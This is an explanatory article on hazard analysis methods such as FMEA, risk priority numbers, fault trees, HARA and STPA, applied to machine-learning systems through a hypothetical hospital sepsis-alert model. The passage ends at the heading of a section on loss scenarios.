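# Hazard analysis and failure-mode awareness in AI system development

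## Hazards, failure modes and known limits

Hazard analysis is the search for ways a system could cause harm. Engineers do it before a system goes into use and continue afterwards. They look for malfunctions, such as a dead sensor or a corrupted file, and for harm that can arise even when every part works as designed. Makers of missiles, aircraft, chemical plants and cars have long relied on it. Developers now apply it to AI systems, mostly those built by machine learning, where a program derives its behaviour from examples rather than from rules written by people.

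Much of the field took shape in American weapons programmes. In 1949 the US military published its guideline on failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a table of how each part can fail and what follows, according to BINUS University's *History of Risk Assessment* (2020). In the 1950s each designer on the Atlas and Titan missiles was responsible for the reliability of one component, and nobody was responsible for checking how the components worked together. The MIT engineer Nancy Leveson reports in *An Introduction to System Safety* (2013) that, as a result, four of the 71 Atlas F missiles blew up in their silos within eighteen months of entering service. The Minuteman missile then became the first weapon with a system safety programme in its contract. In 1962, during a study of Minuteman's launch controls, Bell Telephone Laboratories introduced the fault tree, a diagram that works back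 from an unwanted event to its causes. NASA adopted many of these practices after the Apollo 1 fire of 1967. The first edition of MIL-STD-882, the US Defense Department's general standard for system safety, is dated 15 July 1969, according to Document Center's *MIL-STD-882* entry. Much later, Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, applied the idea of system safety to machine learning, defining safety in terms of risk, harm and the uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge.

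### The basic terms, in a hospital

A hypothetical hospital uses a model to warn ward staff of likely sepsis, a condition in which the body damages its own organs while responding to an infection. The model computes a score from vital signs (heart rate, temperature, blood pressure, breathing rate) and laboratory values, and alerts a nurse when the score passes a threshold. Treatment works best early, so a patient can die if the alert comes late.

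The laboratory upgrades its computer, and the data feed begins to send creatinine in different units. Creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys are failing. A very sick patient's value of 300 micromoles per litre now arrives as 3.4, because the feed sends milligrams per decilitre without stating the unit. The model treats 3.4 as an extremely low reading, so the score drops and no alert goes out. Engineers call this a failure. Ladkin quotes Leveson's 1995 textbook, which defines a failure as a component not performing its intended function under the conditions its specification covers. The failure mode is the specific way the component fails, which here is that the feed delivers a value in the wrong unit.

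The same model has a second weakness. The hospital that supplied its training records sent most cancer patients elsewhere, so the model learned from very few people on chemotherapy. Chemotherapy suppresses white blood cells, and the rise in white-cell count that often accompanies an infection may never appear. The model therefore misses more sepsis in these patients, although every wire and line of code works. That is a known limit, a condition in which the system performs poorly with nothing in it broken. (It is a known limit only if somebody knows. Until then it is just a limit.)

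Both weaknesses lead to the same hazard, in which a patient on the ward has sepsis and the staff have had no warning. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) defines a hazard as a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss under some worst-case set of surrounding conditions. If a nurse happens to notice the patient's confusion and calls a doctor, the hazard was still present even though no harm followed. Leveson and Thomas give the example of a nuclear plant, whose engineers can control the release of radioactive material but not the wind. They also warn against listing "brake failure" as a hazard, since it is only a possible cause of one. An analyst who starts from failures will probably find the unit switch but is more likely to miss the chemotherapy patients, because no component fails in their case.

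Which hazards belong on the list depends on what counts as harm. The car industry's main standard for malfunctions, ISO 26262, limits harm to physical injury or damage to people. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that this is too narrow. They cite driverless taxis in San Francisco that stopped to avoid a crash and got in the way of emergency crews. The fire department eventually reported 74 incidents of interference. Nobody definitively showed that any of them injured a person, but blocking a fire engine plainly adds risk for somebody. On the ward, every false alert similarly takes the nurse's time and attention from another patient.

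Operating conditions are the users, places, inputs and circumstances for which developers designed and tested a system. The car industry calls them the operational design domain. Koopman and Widen note that older safety practice often relied on a human, such as a pilot, to stay within those conditions. An automated system needs some other arrangement. If the sepsis model was developed without children's records, either the software must reject them or a nurse must know not to rely on its output for children. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, and residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place.

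The hazard log is a running record of each hazard and its causes, safeguards, owner and status. The current edition of MIL-STD-882 requires one, which it calls a "hazard tracking system", and a briefing from NDIA (2014), an American defence industry association, places it at the core of the process. An entry for the unit switch might name the interface engineer as owner and list a check that rejects any creatinine value below 20 as the safeguard. The residual risk would include unit changes in other laboratory values, where the wrong number still looks plausible.

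### Reliability and safety

Reliability is the probability that a system performs its intended functions under specified conditions for a specified time. Safety is freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury or damage. Huang and Safie give these definitions in *Addressing Uniqueness and Unison of Reliability and Safety for a Better Integration* and complain that engineers often blur the two concepts.

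A reliable system can be unsafe. In a column in Communications of the ACM, Leveson gives the example of a chemical plant that makes its product without interruption for years while polluting the land around it. A system can also be safe despite an unreliable component. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, observes that AI weather forecasts for aircraft are sometimes wrong, which is usually acceptable because crews receive live measurements and have trained for sudden changes.

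Preventing a hazard can conflict with keeping a system working. Leveson notes that shutting the system down may be the right way to prevent a hazard. For example, a hospital could switch off its model for chemotherapy patients and have nurses examine them every two hours instead. The model would then perform less of its task, but those patients might well be safer.

Reliability and safety should not be separated too sharply. Huang and Safie insist on the distinction, but they also report that most causes of hazards in rocket engines are functional failures of some part, so reliability work and safety work largely coincide there. The sepsis model resembles the rocket engine more than the chemical plant, because its function is to warn, and a missed warning is both a failure to perform and a danger to the patient. Even so, if a model caught every case by alerting on half the ward, it would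 perform its narrow task perfectly, but the staff would learn to ignore it.

### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions. Its companion ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, and so it covers known limits. It attributes these hazards to functional insufficiencies, which are either gaps in the specification or limits of the technology. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) gives the limited range of a front radar as an example of a technological limit. An insufficiency causes harm only when a triggering condition activates it. For the sepsis model, the insufficiency is the thin training data, and the triggering condition is an infected chemotherapy patient whose white-cell count stays low.

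The standard then sorts every relevant scenario by whether it is hazardous and whether the developers know about it. It covers road vehicles, but the same categories are easy to apply to AI systems.

| Scenario | On the ward | What the developers aim to do |
|---|---|---|
| Known, harmless | One temperature reading arrives late, and tests show no effect on alerts | Keep it harmless |
| Known, hazardous | A chemotherapy patient develops sepsis with a low white-cell count | Add safeguards or change the system |
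| Unknown, hazardous | A newly adopted drug slows the heart and hides a usual sign of sepsis | Find it, then treat it as a known hazard |
| Unknown, harmless | A new brand of thermometer rounds its readings differently | Nothing urgent |

The aim is to shrink the two hazardous groups. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) says that hazard identification turns unknown hazards into known ones, and mitigation turns known hazards into safe states. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety argument for a learned pedestrian-braking system, describes the cycle in more detail. Developers verify the system against the hazardous scenarios they know, then run validation tests to look for others and add any they find to the known list. If the remaining risk is too high, they modify the function and repeat the process. A team that searches well will therefore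 see its list of known hazards grow before it shrinks, so a long hazard log is weak evidence that a system is dangerous.

According to *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), the standard's original feature is its explicit treatment of scenarios that are both unknown and unsafe. This is also the hardest part to apply. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) cautions that the size of each group reflects the number of scenarios in it, not their risk, so a team could remove many trivial hazards and still leave a lethal one. Developers also cannot count the unknown scenarios directly, so they have to argue from statistical testing that the group is small enough. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) finds that the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating residual risk but gives no figures for the number or probability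 of hazardous scenarios. Koopman and Widen add that the standard assumes developers can write a complete enough specification before release, which is a lot to assume for public roads.

### Why learned systems strain the older methods

Leveson (2026) points out in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that most safety engineering tools are 50 to 70 years old. They were designed for parts that wear out or break, so they already suit ordinary software poorly. Software does not wear out, and in most software-related losses it did what its developers intended, in a situation where that was dangerous. Machine learning adds further difficulties.

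One difficulty is that a learned model has no written rules for an analyst to question. With a rule such as "alert if blood pressure is below 100 and temperature above 38", an analyst can ask what happens to a patient whose blood pressure is 101. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains that the specification of a learned component is its set of training examples, which is always incomplete because nobody can collect data for every combination of inputs. Developers have to assume that the model behaves smoothly between those examples. The model may also have learned an accidental pattern. For example, one system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background.

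A learned model's overall error rate also depends on the mix of cases it receives, whereas engineers can reuse a valve's failure rate wherever the valve works under similar conditions. Suppose, with invented figures, that the sepsis model misses 10 per cent of cases in patients not on chemotherapy and 50 per cent in those who are. At a hospital where chemotherapy patients make up 2 per cent of sepsis cases, the overall miss rate is 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 50 = 10.8 per cent. At a hospital where they make up 20 per cent, the same model has a miss rate of 0.80 × 10 + 0.20 × 50 = 18 per cent. The National Academies describe the same problem in medical imaging, where developers train a system at a university hospital and then install it somewhere that treats mainly veterans or rural patients.

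Retraining a model on new data can change its response to any input, including inputs it used to handle correctly. For example, adding chemotherapy patients to the training set may improve results for them but worsen results for patients with kidney disease. After an update, the test results in the hazard log still describe the old version. Yet according to the National Academies, a system in a changing world needs continual data collection and retraining to handle new conditions. *We need to act fast to close the NHS AI safety gap* (2025), an opinion piece from Patient Safety Learning, makes the related complaint that England's clinical risk standards were built for predictable software with fixed logic.

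### From awareness to reliability

Knowing about a hazard protects people only if someone records it where those responsible will see it, someone acts on the record, and the action works. Someone must also notice when a later change to the system or its surroundings means the fix may no longer work. For the unit switch, an engineer has to think of the hazard, log it, and get a range check built. The check has to stop a creatinine value of 3.4, and the hospital has to revisit the check when the laboratory changes its equipment.

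The chance that awareness of a given hazard pays off in this way is the product of five chances, each taken on the condition that the earlier links have held:

P(benefit) = P(found) × P(recorded) × P(acted on) × P(action works) × P(later changes noticed)

With invented values of 0.9, 0.9, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.7 for the five links, the product is about 0.23. If the analysts find every hazard, it rises only to 0.25. If the organisation acts on 90 per cent of recorded hazards instead of half, it rises to 0.41. Evidence that a method finds more hazards therefore concerns only one link, and the method's practical value also depends on the other four.

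The military standard is similar. Its eight mandatory elements, as NDIA lists them, range from documenting hazards through reducing and verifying risk to managing it over the system's life. They also include assessing the size of each risk and formally accepting the risk that remains, two steps that the chain leaves implicit.

A system can also become safer without the chain. An engineer may spot the wrong unit and fix it without recording anything. Some safeguards also work against hazards that nobody foresaw. For example, a nurse on a routine round can recognise a septic patient regardless of why the alert is missing. Harm avoided in these ways should not be credited to hazard analysis, unless the analysis is the reason the rounds exist.

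In a 2013 article, Leveson wrote that 70 to 90 per cent of safety-relevant design decisions are made in the concept, requirements and architecture stages. She cites no study for the figure, but the case for looking for hazards early is sound enough. Developers can change the design to address a hazard they find early, but they usually just add a check or a warning for one they find late.

Noticing later changes may be the easiest step to neglect, because it has no natural end. Leveson writes in the 2026 article that accidents usually follow a change in a system or its environment, and that organisations too often skip their own procedures for reviewing changes. AcqNotes' *Element 8 "Manage Life-Cycle Risk"* page reproduces the military rule. The office in charge must keep the hazard record up to date for as long as the system is in service, taking account of new users, interfaces, software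 and missions, and its risk staff must be told about such changes. In the hospital, the laboratory may plan its upgrade without knowing that the sepsis model exists. The patient mix can also change without an upgrade, for instance when a cancer clinic across town closes and its patients start arriving on the ward.

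## Analysing an AI system part by part

In an FMEA, analysts take one part or step at a time, ask how it could fail, and trace each failure to its effect on people. VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023), a guide from the German car industry's quality centre, divides the work into seven steps, which the hospital can follow for its sepsis model.

The team first agrees on what to analyse, for example the path from old patient records to a nurse at the bedside, but not the treatment that follows. It breaks that path into steps and writes down what each one should do. It lists failures only after this, because a failure is a departure from a function, and the team can't spot one until it has stated the function. It then rates the risks, chooses actions to reduce them, and documents the results. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) note in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*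 that the team should be multidisciplinary. For the sepsis model, that means at least a ward nurse, someone from the laboratory and whoever trained the model.

For each failure, the team records a cause, a failure mode and an effect. Barsalou (2022), in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*, points out that the same event can be any of the three, depending on which part of the causal chain the analyst is examining. For example, a shortage of chemotherapy patients in the training records is a failure mode when the team examines data collection, but a cause when it examines the trained model.

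The team then gives each failure three scores from 1 to 10. Severity ranges from 1 for an effect nobody notices to 10 for a danger to life. Occurrence measures how often the cause arises. Detection scores are higher for problems that are harder to detect, so a 10 means existing checks have almost no chance of catching the problem. The scores below are invented.

| Step | Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Existing check | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
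|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Records include too few chemotherapy patients | The supplying hospital sent most cancer patients elsewhere | The model misses sepsis in these patients | Test of overall accuracy | 9 | 6 | 8 | 432 |
| Training | The model treats the mere presence of a lactate result as a sign of sepsis | Doctors ordered the test when they already suspected sepsis | No alert for a patient whom nobody suspects | Review of the most influential inputs | 9 | 5 | 6 | 270 |
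| Use | A nurse takes the lack of an alert as proof that the patient is well | Busy shifts, and months of mostly correct alerts | The nurse cuts the examination short and misses sepsis | Routine rounds | 9 | 7 | 7 | 441 |

Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen. Doctors tend to order a lactate test when they are already worried, so in old records, having a result predicts sepsis well, whatever the result is. A model that relies on this will score well in testing but miss the patients the hospital bought it to find, whose doctors are not yet worried. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), which proposes an FMEA for AI, lists such "shortcut learning" among its model failures. Its list of human and organisational causes includes the problem in the last row, automation bias, which is the habit of relying too much on a machine's output.

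Each action needs an owner and a due date, and the team scores the row again once the action is complete. If the hospital obtained records from a cancer centre and started reporting test results for chemotherapy patients separately, occurrence might fall to 3 and detection to 2. Severity would stay at 9 because a missed case could still kill. Barsalou explains that better prevention or detection rarely changes severity, and that changing it usually requires a different design. If nurses examined every chemotherapy patient every two hours regardless of alerts, a missing alert would cause a shorter delay, and the team could justify lowering the severity score too.

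SAE International's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)* (2026), an engineering standard that covers software as well as hardware, describes FMEA as a living process that should produce better designs, "not forms or databases that are filled out". For a model that developers retrain every few months, that means revisiting the FMEA table each time.

### The risk priority number

The product in the last column is the risk priority number, or RPN:

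RPN = severity × occurrence × detection

Teams have traditionally worked down the list of failure modes from the highest risk priority number (RPN) until time or money ran out. The RPN is simple to calculate, but it can mislead them badly.

Shebl and colleagues compare a failure that scores 3, 8 and 8 for severity, occurrence and detection with one that scores 8, 3 and 8. Both have a risk priority number (RPN), the product of the three scores, of 192. Raising severity by one point increases the RPN by occurrence times detection, which is 64 for the less severe failure and 24 for the more severe one. The less severe failure then ranks higher, at 256 compared with 216.

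The underlying problem is that the scores are ordinal, so they rank failures without measuring how far apart they are. On the hospital scale that Shebl and colleagues describe, an occurrence score of 5 meant once every six months, 8 meant once a month and 9 meant once every three or four days. Going from 5 to 8 therefore multiplies the frequency by six and raises the RPN by 60 per cent, while going from 8 to 9 multiplies the frequency by about eight but raises the RPN by only 12.5 per cent.

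Changing the labels can even reverse a ranking. Suppose two failures are equally hard to detect. The first has severity 4 and occurrence 5, and the second has severity 8 and occurrence 2. Leaving detection aside, their products are 20 and 16, so the first ranks higher. If another hospital labelled the severity of the same two injuries 3 and 10, the products would be 15 and 20, and the second would rank higher.

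The possible results are also unevenly spaced. Three scores from 1 to 10 allow 1,000 combinations but only 120 distinct products, the highest of which are 1,000, 900 and 810. Ciani, Guidi and Patrizi (2019), in *A Critical Comparison of Alternative Risk Priority Numbers*, note that 60, 72 and 120 can each result from 24 combinations, with very different severity scores. *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005) had already called the method "seriously flawed from a technical perspective".

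Adding the scores works better than multiplying them if every extra point on each scale multiplies the underlying quantity by the same factor. The scores then behave like logarithms, and their sum ranks failures by expected harm, which is the frequency of a failure, times the chance that nobody catches it, times the harm that follows. Ciani and colleagues report that the international FMEA standard now offers the sum as an option for scales of this kind. The sum has no gaps between its possible values, and an extra point always changes it by the same amount. But it can take only 28 values, and as many as 75 combinations of scores share one total. Ciani and colleagues found no simple formula that cured every defect without adding another, and concluded that the ordinary RPN is still suitable in many real cases.

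In 2019 the American and German car industry bodies, AIAG and VDA, published a joint handbook that replaces the RPN with a lookup table, which gives each failure an "action priority" of High, Medium or Low. According to AIAG's *(FMEA) Failure Mode & Effects Analysis* page, the carmakers that accept the handbook include General Motors, Ford, BMW and Volkswagen. The table gives most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection. In Barsalou's example, two failures both have an RPN of 120, but one scores 10 for severity, 6 for occurrence and 2 for detection and gets High, while the other scores 2, 6 and 10 and gets Low. If a failure is rated High, the team must act or write down a strong reason why current measures are enough.

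The change was smaller than it sounds, because the older method already required attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its RPN (Quality Digest, 2020). The new table also still gives some failures the same priority. Shebl's two failures are both Medium, and both become High with the extra point. All three sepsis rows are High, so the hospital would have to choose among them on other grounds, such as how soon each fix could be ready.

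Barsalou also simulated 10,000 sets of scores. About 5,100 had an RPN of 100 or more, a common but much-criticised cut-off, and about 3,200 were rated High priority. A team that acted only on High ratings would have less to do and would still address 249 failures that the RPN cut-off would miss. The simulated scores were random, though, and scores in a real FMEA are not spread evenly.

### The ML FMEA

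Car factories use a variant called process FMEA, which examines each step of making a product. Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing The ML FMEA*, apply it to the making of a model. Most of them work at Torc Robotics, a driverless-truck company. They divide machine learning into eleven steps:

1. Decide which data to ask for
2. Gather the data
3. Load them into storage
4. Check their quality
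5. Clean and convert them (preprocessing)
6. Train the model
7. Adjust its settings
8. Study its results and errors
9. Put it into service
10. Confirm that it works on cases it has not seen
11. Learn from its performance in use

(A hospital would want step 10 to happen before any nurse sees an alert.)

A template that teams can adapt lists typical failures and remedies for each step. Teams use guide words such as "missing", "incorrect" and "too little" to think of causes. At the preprocessing step, for instance, "missing" points the team to poor handling of missing values, which can bias the model. The remedy is a standard procedure for cleaning data.

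Tracing one weakness through the pipeline shows the value of analysing each step. The chemotherapy gap enters at step 1 if nobody asks for cancer patients' records, or at step 2 if somebody asks but the hospital has few. The automated checks at step 4 look for outliers, duplicates and missing values. They would pass every record, because the records present are valid and the problem is the ones that are absent. At step 8 the team will see the gap if it analyses errors by type of patient, but not if it relies on a single accuracy figure, which Schmitt and colleagues list as a failure in itself. The results at step 10 will be falsely reassuring if the test records come from the same hospital as the training records. Schmitt and colleagues list that failure too, and the remedy is an independently collected test set.

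Some of their pairings are looser. For inadequate feature engineering (a poor choice of what to compute from the raw data), they recommend recording every transformation, which helps with later debugging but does not supply the missing feature. Many entries are also general enough to fit any model, so the hospital still has to work out which patients and laboratory values are involved. The template also keeps the RPN, which the car industry's handbook had dropped six years earlier.

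In 2025 Schmitt and colleagues presented the method as one part of a wider safety programme and left it to later work to demonstrate its benefits. *The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) reports on applications to driverless vehicles and humanoid robots, with perspectives from aerospace, industrial robotics and defence. Using the method led the team to add two steps. One, "Step Zero", defines the problem and analyses hazards of the whole system before anyone requests data. The other covers the construction of ground truth, the answers from which the model learns. On the ward, ground truth is the label that marks each past patient as septic or not. If the label comes from the discharge diagnosis, patients whose sepsis nobody recognised count as healthy, and the model learns to overlook people like them.

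They also wrote new scoring criteria, because the usual ones proved ambiguous for machine learning. An engineer can count what fraction of parts a worn drill spoils on a production line, but a training set either lacks chemotherapy patients or it does not, so it is unclear what an occurrence score of 6 would measure.

Schmitt and colleagues now call the method "proven". Their abstract describes illustrations and lessons from practice, but it does not give the number of failures prevented or a comparison with teams that worked without the method. Their account is good evidence that engineers in several industries can use the table and found reasons to improve it, but much weaker evidence that the resulting models fail less often.

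### Fault trees and shared causes

In an FMEA, analysts consider failures one at a time. Barsalou calls this a weakness because some harms occur only when several things go wrong together. A fault tree shows those combinations. A machine-learning course at Carnegie Mellon University teaches both methods and has students treat the model as an unreliable component whose mistakes the rest of the system must handle. On the ward, handling those mistakes falls mostly to the nurse.

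```
Sepsis goes untreated
└─ AND
   ├─ The model gives no alert
   │  └─ OR
   │     ├─ Creatinine arrives in the wrong unit
   │     ├─ The patient is on chemotherapy and the score stays low
   │     └─ The alert server is down
   └─ The nurse does not recognise sepsis
      └─ OR
         ├─ The round is late
         └─ The nurse examines the patient but misses the signs
```

The event above an AND gate occurs only if every branch below it occurs, while an OR gate needs only one. Suppose the model misses 20 per cent of sepsis cases, the nurse misses 10 per cent, and every alert leads to treatment. If these misses are independent, the chance that both happen is 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02, so 20 out of 1,000 patients with sepsis go untreated.

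The tree does not establish that independence. The general formula is:

P(untreated) = P(no alert) × P(nurse misses, given no alert)

The last term may be far above 10 per cent, because nurses who have come to trust the system may look less carefully when it gives no alert. If they miss 40 per cent of the cases the model misses, the result is 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.08, or 80 untreated patients in 1,000. Neither the model's performance nor the nurses' skill has changed, and a test of the nurses with the alerts switched off would still show a miss rate of 10 per cent.

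By comparison, nurses on a ward with no model would miss 100 patients in 1,000. At a 40 per cent miss rate the model still helps a little, at 50 per cent it makes no difference, and above that the ward is safer without it.

Trust is one way in which the branches become linked. Another is that the same patients may be hard for both the nurse and the model. Suppose one septic patient in ten shows only faint signs. The model misses 65 per cent of this group and 15 per cent of everyone else, which still averages 20 per cent. The nurse misses 55 per cent and 5 per cent, which still averages 10. Even if the nurse pays no attention to the alerts, the chance that both miss is now:

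0.1 × 0.65 × 0.55 + 0.9 × 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.0425

That is more than double the 2 per cent that the averages suggest, and nearly all the increase comes from the patients with faint signs.

A single fault can also defeat both safeguards at once. If a thermometer reads low, the wrong temperature goes to the model and onto the chart that the nurse reads. The thermometer then belongs under both branches of the tree. With C for the bad thermometer, and A and B for all the other reasons why the model and the nurse might miss a case, the logic simplifies:

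(A or C) and (B or C) = C or (A and B)

If the bad reading can mislead both branches, the AND gate gives no protection against it. Engineers call this a common cause, and they look for it by asking what the branches share, such as a sensor, a power supply, a data feed or a training course. At least for AI systems, this question matters more than the numbers at the bottom of a fault tree, because people and software often work from the same information.

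### HARA and integrity levels

The car industry uses hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) to decide how much effort a hazard deserves, which FMEA and fault trees don't determine. ISO 26262 requires HARA early in development. Analysts imagine a malfunction in a particular driving situation and rate how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises, and how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm.

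| Class | Severity of injury | Exposure to the situation | Controllability by the people involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Light or moderate | Very rare | At least 99% can avoid harm |
| 2 | Severe, survival probable | Under 1% of driving time | At least 90% can avoid harm |
| 3 | Life-threatening or fatal | 1 to 10% of driving time | Fewer than 90% can avoid harm |
| 4 | (not used) | Over 10% of driving time | (not used) |

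In a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), exposure is the chance of being in a situation where a malfunction could cause harm, not the chance of the malfunction itself. Analysts assume the malfunction occurs and determine how rigorously developers must work to prevent it. They express this as an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A, the least demanding, to D, the most demanding.

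The standard gives the level for each combination in a table, which can be reproduced by adding the three class numbers. A total of 10 means level D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Below 7, ordinary quality management is enough. Each rating also has a class 0, for cases such as no injury at all, which removes the need for a level. The sum is easier to defend here than in an FMEA because the classes behave somewhat like logarithms. Neighbouring classes of exposure differ roughly tenfold, and so do the shares of people who fail to avoid harm at the limits of the controllability classes.

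Suppose an automatic braking system mistakes a shadow for an obstacle and brakes hard on a motorway with another vehicle close behind. A collision at that speed could kill, so severity is 3. If cars spend about 5 per cent of their driving time in that situation, exposure is 3. Many drivers could not stop in time, so controllability is 3. The total is 9, so the goal "do not brake hard without cause" gets level C.

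A software check on the camera's output would not lower this rating, because analysts rate the hazard under ISO 26262 without counting the system's own safety mechanisms. Brakes that physically could not slow the car so sharply might lower it. If nine in ten following drivers could then avoid a crash, the controllability rating would fall to 2 and the level to B.

Every component that could violate the goal inherits the goal's level and the stricter rules for design, review and testing that come with it. At level C, random hardware faults that violate the goal must average fewer than one in ten million hours. Developers can sometimes split a demanding requirement between two components at lower levels, such as a level D requirement between two level B components. They must first show that the components are sufficiently independent, which again raises the problem of shared causes. Two neural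 networks trained on the same images would make a poor pair because neither has been trained on anything missing from those images.

Controllability is harder to rate when a machine replaces the driver. A passenger in the back seat of a driverless taxi cannot take the wheel, so analysts can count only on pedestrians and other drivers to avoid harm. On the ward, the equivalent rating would depend on how many nurses catch a case that the model misses. As the fault tree showed, that number can fall considerably once the nurses trust the alerts.

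### Harm without a failed part

The hardware target for the braking system does not cover errors the neural network makes when its chip is working correctly. The chip could easily meet the limit of one fault in ten million hours while the network mistakes a shadow for an obstacle every week, because the network would be computing exactly what its training led it to compute. Zeller therefore argues, in *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning*, that analysing failures is not enough for such systems, and that developers must also examine the weaknesses of the algorithms, as ISO 21448 requires.

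The ML FMEA solves part of the problem by tracing the failure to an earlier step in development. A model that misses sepsis in chemotherapy patients may be working as designed, but the data collection behind it was inadequate, and the team can enter that failure in the table. This only works if someone can identify a step that went wrong.

An AI system can contribute to harm even when every part works as intended. For example, a nurse receives an alert, examines the patient and finds nothing alarming. Hospital policy lets the nurse mute further alerts for that patient for four hours, to keep false alarms from overwhelming the ward. An hour later the patient deteriorates. The model correctly raises the patient's score, but the software mutes the alert, as it was set to do. A doctor looks at the screen, sees no active alert and moves on. A table of failures for each part has no obvious row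 for this, and a fault tree will include it only if the analyst has already thought of it. The danger comes from how individually reasonable rules combine, which is the kind of problem STPA is designed to find.

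## Analysing an AI system as a whole

In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), analysts start from the harms they want to prevent and work down to the commands that could lead to them. The commands may come from software, a nurse or the hospital's management. For the muted alert, analysts would ask who can silence the software, when that would be dangerous, and what the person silencing it needs to know.

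### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Analysts who use older methods usually treat an accident as a chain of events. Leveson and Thomas give the example of a tank that lets in moisture, corrodes, weakens and bursts under pressure. Engineers can break the chain by keeping the moisture out or using thicker metal. This works well if each part behaves the same on its own as it does in the whole system, and if effects do not feed back into their causes. On the ward they do, because the model's record affects how carefully nurses look, which affects how much the patients depend on the model.

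STPA is based on a different account of accidents called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which Leveson set out in her book *Engineering a Safer World*. STAMP treats safety as a problem of control, in which people, software and rules keep a system within safe limits. Accidents happen when that control is inadequate, either because a part fails or because parts that each work properly do not work together safely.

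In Leveson and Thomas's account of the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, the software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as the spacecraft landed. It relied on sensitive sensors in the legs, which normally gave false signals when the legs unfolded, but the software's requirements did not mention this. The software was not supposed to be running at that point, but its developers had started it early to even out the load on the processor. It registered a landing and shut down the engines about 40 metres above the surface.

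The basic unit of the analysis is a control loop, in which a controller sends commands to a process and receives feedback about it. The controller needs a rule for choosing commands and a picture of the process's current state, which engineers call a process model (or, for a person, a mental model). If the picture is wrong, a sensible rule can produce a dangerous command.

Missing feedback can also cause failures that seem to come from a weak part. At the University of Graz, pilots kept breaking the pedals of a flight simulator, although the same pedals survived in real aircraft. A real aircraft's nose dips slightly as it comes to a stop. The simulator did not reproduce the dip, so pilots pressed the brakes longer and harder than necessary. Programming the dip into the simulator was a better solution than buying stronger pedals.

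### Losses and hazards

The analysts begin by listing losses, which can involve anything the people affected value. The hospital might list a patient's death or injury, and the loss of staff time that other patients need.

The first hazard on the ward is that a patient has sepsis and nobody treating them suspects it (H1). The earlier wording, that the staff have had no warning, does not quite fit the muted alert, because the nurse did get a warning, an hour too soon. The second hazard is that staff test or treat patients for sepsis they do not have (H2), which takes time and exposes people to needless antibiotics.

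Leveson and Thomas expect analysts to revise hazards in this way as they learn more. They recommend listing no more than seven to ten hazards. The team then inverts each hazard to get a constraint, such as "staff must suspect sepsis within an hour of its first signs".

### The control structure

The analysts then draw the system as a set of control loops, with the most authority at the top. They can also set out the loops in a table.

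| Controller | What it controls | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital management | Data team | Sets a target for false alerts, approves new versions | Monthly report on the model's accuracy |
| Hospital management | Doctors and nurses | Sets staffing levels and the policy on muting | Incident reports |
| Data team | Model and alert software | Sets the threshold and the length of a mute, releases new versions | Logs of scores and alerts |
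| Doctor | Nurse | Orders tests and antibiotics | Nurse's reports, the chart, the alert screen |
| Nurse | Alert software | Mutes alerts | Alerts and scores |
| Nurse | Patient's care | Examines the patient, gives treatment | Vital signs, the patient's appearance |

The model's alert to the nurse is harder to classify. It is feedback if the nurse may ignore it, but it works as a command if hospital policy requires the nurse to call a doctor every time. Leveson and Thomas say that misclassification rarely matters much, because analysts later examine both missing commands and missing feedback.

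The table shows that the data team chose the four-hour mute, but its logs contain scores and alerts, not what happened to the patients, so the team has no way to learn that four hours is too long. Management can't learn this either, because its monthly report measures the accuracy of the model's scores, which stays the same however many correct alerts the software mutes.

### Unsafe control actions

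For each command, the analysts ask how it could lead to a hazard if a controller withholds it, gives it, mistimes it, or stops it too soon or too late. Leveson and Thomas call these four categories "provably complete". A command of the wrong size, such as too small a dose, falls under "given".

| Command | Withheld | Given | Mistimed | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software alerts the nurse | No alert for a chemotherapy patient with sepsis (H1) | Alert for a patient who has a fever but no infection (H2) | Alert arrives three hours after the score passes the threshold (H1) | Alert leaves the screen before anyone has read it (H1) |
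| Nurse mutes a patient's alerts | Nurse leaves repeated alerts on for a patient already under treatment while another patient's alert sits below them (H1) | Nurse mutes alerts for a patient in the early stages of sepsis (H1) | Nurse mutes alerts before examining a patient with sepsis (H1) | Mute stays on after the patient gets worse (H1) |
| Data team releases a new version | No new version after a cancer clinic's patients move to the ward (H1) | New version misses more sepsis in kidney patients (H1) | Release comes before anyone has tested it with the laboratory's new units (H1) | Not applicable, because a release happens at one moment |

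Each entry needs a context, because muting alerts is not dangerous in itself. If it were, the hospital would not allow it. The context has to be the patient's real condition, not what somebody believes about it. "The nurse mutes alerts while wrongly thinking the patient is well" mixes the unsafe action with its cause, which belongs in the next step.

An entry stays on the list even if a safeguard exists. The nurse might catch the patient whose alerts are off during routine rounds, but Leveson and Thomas want analysts to consider what happens if a round is late.

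### Loss scenarios

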